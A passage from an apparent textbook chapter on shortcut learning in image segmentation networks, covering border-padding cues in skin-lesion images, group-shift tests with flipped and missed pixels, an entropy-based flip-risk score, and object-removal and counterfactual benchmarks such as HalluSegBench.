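Agreement can't exceed 100, so a mean of 91.51 with a standard deviation of 19.6 implies that most femur masks hardly changed while a few changed drastically. The recordings thus support the claim that the marks affect the first network, without relying on inpainted test images. But only ten of the recordings show the cervix, and agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since a network that drew the same wrong outline before and after would score 100.

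It's less certain that the remedy would help elsewhere. Training on inpainted images made no clear difference when Mikolaj and colleagues tested their classifiers on unmarked scans from another country. Accuracy was 80.5% without it and between 79.2% and 80.8% with it. Those scans also differed in other ways, such as including earlier stages of pregnancy, which may have mattered more than the marks.

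### Lesions in the middle of the picture

The second example from Lin and colleagues has no counterpart in the bird test because the cue comes partly from the network's design. People usually center a skin lesion when they photograph it, so in ISIC 2017, a standard dataset of these photographs, pixels near the border are almost always background.

Geirhos and colleagues noted about the stars and moons that position alone shouldn't help a convolutional network, but this is strictly true only away from the image border.

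A convolution computes each output value from a small window of pixels, often 3 by 3. At the border, part of the window falls outside the image, and most segmentation networks fill that part with zeros (*zero padding*) so that the output has as many pixels as the input. Each further layer takes in a wider area, so after several layers the zeros influence a band of pixels along the border. The strip of zeros is unlike anything in a photograph of skin, and the network can use it to estimate how far a pixel is from the edge.

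The padding and the centred lesions create a shortcut only together. The padding makes border pixels recognisable, and because the lesions are centred, the training data associate those pixels with "background".

To test this, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, so that a lesion from the middle now touched the border. They trained one U-Net, a common segmentation network, on the original photographs and another on the quarters. They divided the images into rings around the centre and computed Dice for each ring. The first network's score fell steadily towards the border, where the network labelled hardly any pixels as lesion. The second network's score did not depend on distance from the centre.

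Scoring by ring handles a cue that varies within an image, because the pixels in each ring have similar cue values. However, the researchers resized all images to 256 by 256 pixels, so lesions appear larger in the quarters than in the original photographs. The first network might have done worse for that reason too, although a change of scale alone would not obviously cause more errors near the border. The researchers also moved a lesion towards the edge. The network's labels stayed the same for the part in the interior, but it missed more and more of the part near the border.

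The simplest remedy is to crop training photographs at random, so that lesions also appear near the border. Another is to fill the padding with reflected or copied pixels from nearby. Lin and colleagues prefer cropping because it removes the association between lesions and position, whereas a reflected border still looks different from ordinary skin and a network might learn to recognise it. They leave open whether vision transformers have the same problem. These networks don't need the padding, but they usually receive the position of each patch, which could serve as the same cue.

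One of the paper's reviewers considered both examples self-evident and artificial, and thought that random cropping had largely solved the second. In their published reply, Lin and colleagues pointed to other papers whose figures show networks missing lesions near the border, and to phone apps, where patients may not centre the lesion. They also cited a survey that found random cropping in fewer than 15% of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014. They suggest that researchers may avoid random cropping because it can cut out the lesion, a drawback that makes it less attractive when the validation images are centred too. The shortcut does not lower a network's score on such images, so the ordinary held-out test gives developers no reason to crop.

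## Running the group-shift test on a segmentation model

When Lin and colleagues removed the calipers from ultrasound scans, the Dice scores fell, but the researchers could not tell from the scores whether the network had missed a structure or mistaken it for another. Achara and colleagues designed a group-shift test that separates these errors. As with classifiers, they train one network at ρ = 0.95 and another on a balanced set of the same size, and run both on balanced test images. They count how many object pixels each network assigned to the wrong object class and how many it missed.

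### Birds, cats and dogs

The first dataset, Waterbirds-Seg, puts birds on land and water as the original Waterbirds does, and uses the bird masks as the correct answers. The second, COCO-CD, consists of COCO photographs of cats and dogs, with the indoor or outdoor scene as the cue. Indoor cats and outdoor dogs are the aligned groups. The number of images in each group is:

| Dataset and split | Each aligned group | Each conflicting group | Total |
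|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-Seg, training, ρ = 0.95 | 1,167 | 62 | 2,458 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, training, ρ = 0.5 | 615 | 615 | 2,460 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, validation | 74 | 74 | 296 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, test | 642 | 642 | 2,568 |
| COCO-CD, training, ρ = 0.95 | 792 | 42 | 1,668 |
| COCO-CD, training, ρ = 0.5 | 417 | 417 | 1,668 |
| COCO-CD, validation | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| COCO-CD, test | 125 | 125 | 500 |

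The two classes are the same size in every split, whereas the original Waterbirds training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird. Class imbalance therefore can't explain why a network misclassifies birds here.

An automatic rule assigns the scene labels in COCO-CD by comparing the areas of indoor and outdoor surroundings, so Achara and colleagues checked 200 of the labels by eye, 50 from each group. They found two scenes ambiguous and agreed with the rule on 196 of the other 198. Sampling each group separately matters because a low overall error rate can hide many errors in a rare group. The rule was right for 48 of the 49 unambiguous outdoor cats and all 50 indoor dogs. With so few images per group, the true error rate could still be several per cent, but that would have little effect on a balanced test set.

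### Correct, flipped and missed pixels

The split considers only the pixels that belong to an object in the correct mask. Each is either correct, flipped (labelled as the other object class) or missed (labelled as background). If there are N such pixels,

$$\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N} + \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N} + \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N} = 1.$$

Suppose a landbird covers 200 pixels, and a network labels 150 of them "landbird", 30 "waterbird" and 20 "background". The network also labels 10 pixels of the surrounding forest "landbird".

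| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150/200 | 75% |
| Flipped | 30/200 | 15% |
| Missed | 20/200 | 10% |
| Landbird IoU | 150/(150 + 10 + 50) | 0.71 |
| IoU with the two bird classes merged | 180/(180 + 10 + 20) | 0.86 |

The ten forest pixels lower both IoU scores but don't affect the split. A network that labelled the entire photograph "landbird" would score 100% on the split, so researchers need to report the merged IoU as well.

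Misses can also hide flips, because a pixel labelled "background" can't also be labelled as the wrong bird. If the network had missed 100 of the 200 pixels and flipped 30 of the rest, the flipped share would still be 15%, even though the network would have mislabelled 30% of the bird pixels it found. When two networks miss very different numbers of pixels, it helps to divide the flips by the pixels found as well as by all the object's pixels.

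### Twice as many errors on birds

The table shows results on Waterbirds-Seg for a segmentation network built on ResNet-50 and trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifying pixels. For each pixel, cross-entropy is the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

| Training set | Correct | Flipped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 91.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
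| ρ = 0.95 | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |

The stronger correlation doubled the share of misclassified bird pixels, from 8.3% to 16.6%. Flips account for 6.9 points of the increase and misses for 1.4. The network trained at ρ = 0.95 still detected 96% of the bird pixels but assigned many more of them to the wrong class.

Random variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the increase in flips. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so the cautious assumption is that each bird is entirely flipped or not flipped. If the birds were also the same size, the margin of error on the 6.9-point increase would be about ±1.6 points.

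These figures pool all four groups, so they understate the problem on conflicting images. If birds cover the same total area in the aligned and conflicting images, the overall rate of 12.6% means the network flipped at most 25.2% of bird pixels in the conflicting images, which would happen if it flipped none in the aligned ones. A network that classified birds only by their background would flip every bird pixel in the conflicting images, or 50% overall, so this one evidently used the birds too.

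Achara and colleagues also scored the groups separately. They report that, on both datasets, a stronger correlation widened the gap between aligned and conflicting groups and increased flips in the conflicting ones. Smaller gaps remained after balanced training, and they attribute these to other structure in the data and the limited number of images.

### Group DRO and other training objectives

Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment with MiT-B2, a transformer, in place of ResNet-50, and with three alternatives to plain cross-entropy:

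- Cross-entropy plus *Dice loss*, which is one minus the Dice coefficient, calculated from the network's probabilities. It rewards overlap with the correct mask directly.
- Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss.
- A version of CutMix, which pastes pieces of some training images into others. Here it alters the backgrounds.

Group DRO extends easily to segmentation when the loss is cross-entropy. If image i has P pixels and p_ij is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of pixel j, the loss of group g is

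$$L_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log p_{ij}.$$

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm updates a group's weight using one image at a time. This works with cross-entropy because a group's loss is the average of its images' losses. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* that Dice loss doesn't have this property. Suppose a network finds 900 of one bird's 1,000 pixels and 10 of another's 100, with no false positives. The average Dice over the two images is 0.56, but the Dice for their pooled pixels is 0.91. The group's loss therefore depends on how its images are combined, and Lee and colleagues say this makes training unstable. They used cross-entropy alone for group DRO.

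A second difficulty is that L_g counts every pixel. If a bird fills 10% of the picture and the network flips a fifth of the bird, only 2% of the picture is wrong. Another group might have no flips but a larger loss, because it has more errors along the birds' outlines. Group DRO would then concentrate on the outlines. This may be one reason Group DRO doesn't remove flips, though the published results don't test this explanation.

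On Waterbirds-Seg, the stronger correlation again mainly increased flips, while misses stayed comparatively low, across all four objectives and both networks. The objective had little effect on overlap. At ρ = 0.95, the ResNet-50 network's IoU for landbirds and waterbirds was 0.71 and 0.76 with Dice loss, 0.73 and 0.75 with group DRO, and 0.72 and 0.75 with CutMix.

### A weaker result on cats and dogs

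The results on COCO-CD are less consistent. The table gives the shares of cat and dog pixels, in per cent, that each network flipped and missed:

| Network and objective | Flipped, ρ = 0.5 | Flipped, ρ = 0.95 | Missed, ρ = 0.5 | Missed, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 8.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| ResNet-50, with Dice loss | 7.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
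| ResNet-50, CutMix | 14.9 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| MiT-B2, cross-entropy | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| MiT-B2, with Dice loss | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| MiT-B2, group DRO | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| MiT-B2, CutMix | 3.0 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Flips increased with the correlation in six of the eight rows and fell in the other two. The two decreases are consistent with the claim that flips increased in the conflicting groups, because the table pools all four groups. A network that relies more on the scene may flip more pixels in conflicting images but fewer in aligned ones, where the scene suggests the right animal. Because the pooled flip rate can fall as the correlation grows stronger, it isn't a reliable measure by itself.

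Flips also don't make up most of the added errors here, although they did for birds. For MiT-B2 with cross-entropy, flips rose by 0.8 points and misses by 0.9. With Dice loss, flips fell by 0.8 points but misses rose by 1.6, so the network still got more pixels wrong at ρ = 0.95.

At ρ = 0.95, all three remedies reduced flips for ResNet-50, by 0.5 to 1.7 points compared with cross-entropy. They all increased flips for MiT-B2, where CutMix more than doubled them. Changing the network mattered much more than changing the objective. With cross-entropy, MiT-B2 flipped 3.3% of the pixels, compared with 11.6% for ResNet-50. MiT-B2 also flipped far fewer pixels after balanced training, so it was probably better at telling cats from dogs in general.

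Most of these differences could be due to chance. The test set has only 500 images, so under the same cautious assumption as for the birds, the 3.2-point increase for ResNet-50 with cross-entropy has a margin of error of ±3.7 points. Of the eight changes in flips, only the 4.7-point rise for MiT-B2 with CutMix clearly exceeds its margin. Comparing the two networks image by image would give narrower margins.

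A larger test set would not show how much the results vary between training runs. The COCO-CD table gives one value for each setting, with no standard deviation or number of runs. The ResNet-50 trained with CutMix on balanced data got only 70% of the pixels right, far below any other network in the table. Balanced data seems unlikely to be the cause, since the same recipe got 77.9% right at ρ = 0.95. One unlucky run on balanced data could have produced the apparent improvement at ρ = 0.95, and repeating the training a few times would show whether it did.

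### Filling in the background or the object

Flips could arise because the background overrides the network's evidence about the bird, or because biased training made the network worse at recognising the bird. To investigate, Achara and colleagues used the correct masks to make two versions of the test images, one with the background replaced by the average pixel colour and one with the object filled with that colour. They left out the networks trained with CutMix, whose training images already had altered backgrounds.

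For each version, they subtracted the flip rate after training at ρ = 0.5 from the rate after training at ρ = 0.95. The difference was largest when only the background remained, as expected if biased training makes a network rely more on the scene. A smaller difference appeared when only the object remained, mainly on Waterbirds-Seg, so the networks trained at ρ = 0.95 were somewhat worse at naming a bird even when no background could mislead them. The classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on grey backgrounds showed a similar but small effect of about one percentage point.

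The networks' internal features are consistent with this. Achara and colleagues averaged the features over the object's pixels, reduced them to a few components and trained a simple classifier to predict the cue from them. After training at ρ = 0.95, a few components were enough to predict it. But features at a bird's pixels also include some information about its surroundings, and a network can encode the cue without using it. The result shows that the bird's features contained information about the water, but not that this information changed the class the network assigned to the bird.

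The version with the object filled in is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds-Seg, the networks trained at ρ = 0.95 reached a merged IoU of about 0.80 or more even though every bird was a patch of uniform colour. Achara and colleagues conclude that the background alone can locate the bird. However, the patch has the bird's exact outline, so the networks could have used the patch itself to locate the bird.

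A uniformly filled object may still be recognizable from its outline, a possibility the paper doesn't address. If so, the high IoU may only show that the networks can trace a bird-shaped patch. The outline could also reveal the kind of bird, since a duck and a sparrow have different silhouettes.

Research on classifiers gives reason to suspect this. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class, which distorts estimates of what a model relies on. They also note that scattered grey or black squares make ResNets more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword". *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the simple example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Blanking out the object removes all its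 pixels, but the position of the blank area still gives the answer.

On COCO-CD, some networks labelled the filled cats and dogs as background, which is evidence that an outline isn't always enough to detect an animal. Achara and colleagues therefore put little weight on those flip rates, because a network that finds no animal can't misname one. The bird images may be easier because the birds are pasted in. A network trained on such images could learn to detect the edges of a cut-out, some of which might remain after the filling.

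The network trained on balanced data can be used to check whether the filling removed all information about the kind of bird. Water did not predict either kind in its training data, so without that information it would do no better than chance, and about half of the pixels it labelled as a bird in the balanced test set would have the wrong kind. A clearly lower share would mean that the outline, or perhaps the size, still reveals which bird it is.

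This check needs a separate score for each group. A network that followed the background perfectly would also misname half of the pixels overall, but all of its errors would be in the conflicting images. Another control is to fill a rectangle around the object, as Xiao and colleagues did for classifiers. This hides the object's outline but still shows its approximate size and position.

### A warning score that needs no correct mask

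Counting flips requires correct masks, which new images don't have. Achara and colleagues therefore propose a *flip-risk score*, which measures how uncertain the network is about which object it has found.

For each pixel, a bird segmentation network gives probabilities for landbird, waterbird and background. The score ignores the background and rescales the other two to add up to one:

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{landbird}}}{p_{\text{landbird}} + p_{\text{waterbird}}}.$$

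The uncertainty of the pixel is the entropy of this two-way choice,

$$h = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is 1 when both birds are equally likely and 0 when the network is certain. The flip-risk score of an image is the average of h over all the pixels that the network labels as either bird.

Suppose two pixels both belong to a landbird:

| | Landbird | Waterbird | Background | q | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
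| Pixel 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.556 | 0.99 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.15 |

The network labels pixel 1 correctly, but its uncertainty is close to the maximum. It flips pixel 2 with little uncertainty. If these were the only two bird pixels in the image, the score would be 0.57.

Leaving out the background keeps uncertain outlines from raising the score. A pixel at the edge of a bird might have probabilities of 0.54 for landbird, 0.01 for waterbird and 0.45 for background. The two bird classes total 0.55, so the pixel is almost as likely to be background as bird, but h is only 0.13 because nearly all of that 0.55 is for landbird.

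To test the score, Achara and colleagues sorted the test images by it, divided them into ten equal bins and averaged the flip rate in each. For both datasets, both networks and every objective, the flip rate was close to zero in the lowest bins and rose steeply in the highest. Nearly all flips were in the highest bins after balanced training, but after training at ρ = 0.95 they were more common and began in lower bins. The pattern was the same using all true object pixels instead of those the network labelled as objects. Group DRO and CutMix often reduced flips in the low and middle bins, but many remained in the highest one.

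A person with time to check a tenth of the masks could therefore start with the highest scores. The ranking alone doesn't show how high a score has to be to be worrying, which requires some images with correct masks. A high score also doesn't show what caused it, since a blurred bird can be as hard to name as one on a misleading background.

### What a confident network would hide

The score works best when a network uses both the bird and the background. In an earlier example, a duck added 2 to a classifier's total for "waterbird" and a forest subtracted 3. If a segmentation network combines evidence about each pixel in the same way, the total is −1, which the standard logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.27 for "waterbird", giving an h of 0.84. On a lake, the background would add 3 instead, so the total would be 5 and h only 0.06. The score would therefore correctly flag the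 duck in the forest.

If the network uses only the background, its total is −3 in the forest and 3 on the lake. The score h is then 0.28 in both places, even though the network misclassifies every duck in a forest and none on a lake. The score therefore fails for the networks that depend most on the shortcut.

In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a classifier that uses two features, only one of which determines the label. When the features are correlated in the training data, the classifier's boundary tilts, leaving large regions where it is confidently wrong. A method that chooses which images to label by picking the most uncertain ones would never pick from those regions. They also argue that the classifier is more uncertain on average about images that break the correlation, which agrees with the results from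 Achara and colleagues. But its uncertainty about any single image can be misleading.

Trained classifiers provide similar evidence. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers decline to answer when their confidence was low. Average accuracy on the remaining examples rose on all five datasets, two of them text, but the worst group often benefited much less. On CelebA, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more often, because many of the classifier's most confident answers in the group were wrong. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

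The ten-bin test sorts all images together, so a good overall pattern could hide confident flips in a conflicting group. Sorting each group separately would reveal them. Another useful experiment would test whether group DRO makes the score more dependable. Jones and colleagues found that declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in every group when they trained the classifier with group DRO.

Averaging h over the image may also miss partial flips. If a network confidently labels the front half of a duck "waterbird" and the back half "landbird", h may be high only along the line between them, so the average could be low. You can detect this error without a correct mask, because a single bird can't belong to both classes.

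### From two classes to real uses

Achara and colleagues chose the simplest setting in which flips can occur, with two object classes and a cue with two values, and did not test a practical application. With more classes, a label could flip to the class that the background suggests or to an unrelated one. Counting these flips separately would help distinguish the effect of the cue from general confusion.

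Every image in the two datasets contains an object, so the test can't show whether a network would mark a waterbird on an empty lake. COCO-CD also leaves out photographs with both a cat and a dog, where a network would be wrong to give every animal pixel the same label.

Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline three structures in heart scans from 4,221 White and 15 Black people. The median Dice was 0.896 for White and 0.846 for Black test subjects, a gap of 0.050. Group DRO narrowed the gap to 0.028. Showing the network scans from both groups equally often narrowed it to 0.003, but that network also used Dice loss, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

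Cropping the scans to the heart was enough by itself to reduce the gap to 0.028, which suggests that the area around the heart contributed to it. But this is not a group-shift test, because all three structures appear in every group and ethnicity doesn't predict a pixel's label. Lee and colleagues averaged Dice over the three structures, so their scores don't show whether the networks missed parts of the heart or confused one structure with another.

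Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, come closer to a practical version of the bird test. The task is to classify how badly each building was damaged in a disaster, and the cue is the condition of the buildings around it. They evaluated nine models, several of which label every pixel. For those, they averaged the probabilities over each building's footprint and took the most likely damage level. This gives one answer per building but hides cases where the prediction flips for only some of the building's pixels.

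A damaged building counted as isolated if fewer than a quarter of its neighbours within about 30 metres were damaged. All nine models missed between a third and a half of these buildings. Buildings whose damage status differed from their neighbours' made up only 3.6% of the test set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than four percentage points of overall accuracy.

Guo and colleagues had no balanced training set for comparison, and isolated damage may simply be harder to recognise. To test whether the models relied on the neighbourhood, they also moved intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. Outside flood zones, the models called 73–87% of these buildings damaged. The researchers conclude that the models do rely on the neighbourhood, but that isolated damage is also rare and looks different.

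They treated floods separately because the official damage scale counts water around a building as damage. The surroundings therefore help define the label, and a model that ignored them would be wrong.

How much the shortcut matters also depends on the disaster. In the non-flood test data, 10% of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, 75 of 176 damaged buildings (43%) did.

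## Editing images to test a segmentation model

Editing an image can change the correct labels for some of its pixels, so a researcher testing a segmentation model has to decide how to score each part of the edited image before running the model. If each image had only one label, she would only have to check that the label was still correct.

### Which pixels keep their labels

When a tester removes a parked car from a street photograph by inpainting, the pixels outside the edited area don't change, so their labels still hold. The tester knows only that the edited area no longer contains a car. The inpainting network may have painted road, a kerb or part of a shop front there, and nobody has labelled the result. The tester can exclude these pixels from the score, or check only that the segmentation model no longer labels them "car".

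Keeping the old labels would make a correct model appear to fail. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels of road and a 2,000-pixel car, and an edit replaces the car with road. A perfect model will label all 12,000 pixels as road, but the old labels count 2,000 of them as false positives, so road IoU falls from 1.00 to 10,000/12,000, or 0.83. If the edited area is excluded from scoring, IoU stays at 1.00. This area is usually a little larger than the object, because editors enlarge the editing mask to avoid leaving a rim of the object behind.

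Other edits need different rules:

| Edit | Inside the object's area | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Exclude, or require only that the old class is absent | Labels hold |
| Replace it with another object | New mask and new name; a request for the old object should return an empty mask | Labels hold |
| Repaint its surface | Same mask, same name | Labels hold |
| Change its material | Same mask, possibly a new name | Labels hold |
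| Replace its surroundings | Same mask, same name | Exclude, unless someone labels the new scene |

### Removing cars from street scenes

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used object removal to test a segmentation model on ADE20K. They worked with 140 of its classes and removed objects from 90 of them. The other 50, such as sky and road, usually cover too much of the picture to fill in convincingly. For the same reason, they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image. The test works as follows:

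1. Run the model on the original photograph and compute the IoU of each class.
2. Remove one object, such as a car, and fill the gap with an inpainting network.
3. Run the model again and compute the IoU of the other classes in the rest of the image.
4. Count a class as affected if its IoU has changed by at least a threshold t.

For a class i and a removed object j, the result is the share of images affected:

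$$AR(i,j) = \frac{\text{images in which } |\Delta \text{IoU}_i| \ge t \text{ after removing } j}{\text{images that contain both } i \text{ and } j}.$$

The model was UperNet, a segmentation network built here on ResNet-50. Removing cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one published example, once the car is removed, the model marks a sidewalk where there is only road. Roads and sidewalks can look alike, but cars are normally only on roads, so a car helps to tell them apart.

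These percentages depend on t, so they aren't comparable with results that use another threshold. They also include improvements, although most of the changes were for the worse. Removing a lamp helped the model segment ceiling lights, and removing an armchair helped it segment chairs and sofas, presumably because the model had been confusing the removed objects with the ones that remained.

Not every dependence is a shortcut, either. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of images, often because the model relabelled the pot as a trash can. Shetty and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an empty pot looks like a trash can. It is still a label flip by the definition in the previous section, but whether it matters depends on whether a person could recognise the pot without the plant.

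Counting the unedited sidewalk pixels whose predicted label changed from "sidewalk" to "road" would show whether removing cars makes the model confuse the two or just makes it less accurate overall.

### Photographs that never had a car

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. They did this for the standard model and for one that they had trained on edited photographs as well. The table gives IoU:

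| Photographs | Number | Road, standard | Road, edited training | Sidewalk, standard | Sidewalk, edited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars | 258 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars | 149 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On unedited photographs, the standard model's sidewalk IoU is 27 points lower when there are no cars. But the photographs with and without cars show different places. A street without cars might be a village lane or a path through a park, where the edge of the sidewalk is harder for anyone to see, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the cars. The edited pairs show the same street but may contain traces of the edit. The two results support each other because neither flaw can explain both.

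Shetty and colleagues removed one object from each edited training image. They tried ignoring the missing pixels and, alternatively, penalising the model for assigning the removed class there, but the choice of object mattered more than how they handled the pixels. Picking objects at random lowered mean IoU on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320, because it often selected beds, sofas and other large objects that the inpainting network replaced badly. The best version removed classes that were already easy for the model and penalised it for still predicting them, which raised mean IoU to 0.385.

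With this training, removing another object affected the segmentation of the road in at most 9% of images and of the sidewalk in at most 14%. On the unedited photographs without cars, sidewalk IoU rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The gap between photographs with and without cars narrowed from 27 points to 19, so either the model still relies on cars to some extent or the streets without cars are harder to segment.

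Another experiment gave larger but less consistent gains. Shetty and colleagues trained models on only three classes (car, road and sidewalk), using 3,317 images that contained at least two of them, and tested on images that contained just one. Standard training scored 0.520, and training with edited copies scored 0.646. Standard training reached 0.670 when the training set also included single-class images. But on the full test set, the model trained with edited copies scored 0.82 without single-class images in its training set and 0.742 with them. Adding real photographs should not normally lower the score by eight points, so scores may vary considerably between training runs.

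### Could inpainting traces explain the result?

Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting could not have caused the changes in segmentation, because the changes were sparse. Most removals had little effect on most classes, while a few pairs, such as cars and sidewalks, showed strong effects. If the model were reacting to inpainting, they reason, every removal would affect the segmentation.

This rules out a model that reacts to inpainting anywhere in the picture, but not one that reacts only to nearby inpainting. Cars stand on roads and next to sidewalks, so removing them leaves an inpainted patch beside those classes. The patch left by a lamp is more likely to be next to a ceiling or a wall. Inpainting traces that affect only nearby predictions would therefore also produce a sparse pattern. The threshold discards small changes, which makes the pattern even sparser.

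Their appendix has a better control, a sham edit. They flipped the object's mask from left to right and inpainted the area it then covered, which left the car in place and changed a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere. Street scenes are often roughly symmetrical, so the flipped mask has a fair chance of covering a similar surface. In the examples they show, the sham edit barely changed the model's output, whereas removing the object changed it substantially.

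A few examples can't show how often this holds. Running the same control on the whole dataset would give a percentage to compare with the 22%. If flipped masks affected the sidewalk segmentation in 3% of images, for instance, most of the effect would come from the missing cars, but at 15% most of it could come from the inpainting.

### A mouse classifier that follows the keyboard

Shetty and colleagues applied the same edits to a classifier that gives each image a score for each of the 80 object classes in COCO. For a photograph of a desk, they made one copy without the keyboard, one without the monitor, and so on. The "keyboard" score should be higher on every copy that still has the keyboard than on the copy that has lost it:

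$$S_i(I - j) \ge S_i(I - i) \quad \text{for every other object } j,$$

where S_i is the score for class i and I − j is the image without object j.

The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. One photograph scored 4.67 for "keyboard" with the keyboard removed, but 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. Scores for "mouse" broke the rule in 95% of cases, even though the classifier's average precision for that class was 0.88 on ordinary test images. Zebras, elephants and giraffes caused few violations, perhaps because they look distinctive.

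The 34% figure includes every case where even one copy breaks the rule, so crowded photographs have more chances to fail. The rate is 24% when the copy without the keyboard is compared to the average of the other copies.

Training on copies of the images with a random object removed reduced violations only from 34% to 32%, while adding the rule to the training loss reduced them to 25%. But on UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations, removing objects raised mean average precision from 0.50 to 0.54, while adding the rule raised it only to 0.52. A remedy needs testing on unedited photographs because the two methods ranked differently on edited and real images.

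### Requests for an object that is no longer there

Many newer segmentation models take an image and a text prompt, such as "the blue bus", and return a mask of whatever the prompt names, rather than using a fixed list of classes. If the image has no blue bus, the correct mask is empty. A model that has learned to associate buses with bus stops might mark something else at the stop.

Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, built HalluSegBench to test for this. It has 3,673 pairs of images. In one pair, for example, the original shows a blue bus and the edited copy has a yellow taxi in its place. Each pair gives four tests:

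| Image | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with bus | "blue bus" | Mask of the bus |
| Original, with bus | "yellow taxi" | Empty mask |
| Edited, with taxi | "yellow taxi" | Mask of the taxi |
| Edited, with taxi | "blue bus" | Empty mask |

Some prompts describe the object directly, while others, such as "item used for watering plants", require an inference. The researchers made the edits with GPT-4o's image generator, produced masks for the new objects with another model, and discarded faulty pairs by hand.

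Their first measure, the *visual ΔIoU*, is the IoU between the bus and the mask for "blue bus" in the original image, minus the IoU between the taxi and the mask for "blue bus" in the edited copy. It is high if the model marks the bus accurately and doesn't mark the taxi. They compute the *textual ΔIoU* the same way, but change the prompt instead of the image.

The second measure, the *Confusion Mask Score* (CMS), applies only when the correct mask is empty. Ordinary IoU is zero for every non-empty mask in that case, whether the model has marked three pixels or the whole taxi. If M is the object that is actually there, C the marked pixels on that object and N the marked pixels elsewhere, then with the weight the researchers chose,

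$$\text{CMS} = \frac{3|C| + |N|}{3|M|}.$$

If the taxi covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 600 of them plus 300 pixels of street, the score is (1,800 + 300)/3,000 = 0.70. An empty mask scores 0, and a mask that covers exactly the taxi scores 1. The score has no upper limit, and a mask that covers 3,000 pixels of street and none of the taxi would also score 1.

The table shows results for direct descriptions. LISA, Seg-Zero, VisionReasoner and SESAME are existing models, and RobustSeg is the researchers' own. Lower CMS and higher ΔIoU are better.

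| Model | CMS, original image | CMS, edited image | Textual ΔIoU | Visual ΔIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Li, Juvekar and colleagues conclude that changing the image misleads models more than changing the prompt. CMS scores support this for eight of the nine models in the full comparison, all except VisionReasoner. The ΔIoU results are less clear because three models, including Seg-Zero, do better when the image changes.

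ΔIoU also mixes two abilities. A model that finds the bus with an IoU of 0.5 and never marks the taxi gets 0.5, and so does one that finds the bus with an IoU of 0.9 and overlaps the taxi by 0.4. A value near zero may mean that the model marked the taxi as "blue bus" or that it failed to find the bus. The researchers attribute the many values near zero to masks for absent objects, but some could come from failures to find objects that are present.

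The scene may not be the cause of a high CMS. In a separate test with unedited photographs, where some prompts named absent objects, LISA, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner were right about whether the object was present only 51% of the time. A model that always draws a mask would get about the same result if half the objects were absent. Such a model would mark the taxi even if the scene had no influence on it. To check for this, one could prompt the model for an object unrelated to the scene, such as a giraffe. If it still marks the taxi, the error is not specific to buses.

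Comparing image changes with prompt changes has another weakness, because the prompt tests use original photographs while the image tests use photographs altered by a generator. The researchers instructed the generator to leave everything outside the object alone, but it may not have done so. Replacing the blue bus with another blue bus would show how much the generation alone affects the masks.

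RobustSeg learned from all four combinations of image and prompt, with an empty mask as the target for two of them. Since every edited training image came with one valid and one invalid prompt, the model could not use traces of the edit to determine when to leave the mask empty. Its CMS was 46% lower than SESAME's on original images but only 6% lower on edited ones. On the unedited photographs with false prompts, it was right about the object's presence 83.4% of the time, compared with 79.8% for SESAME, so the training also helped when the test images were not edited.

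### A teddy bear in the snow

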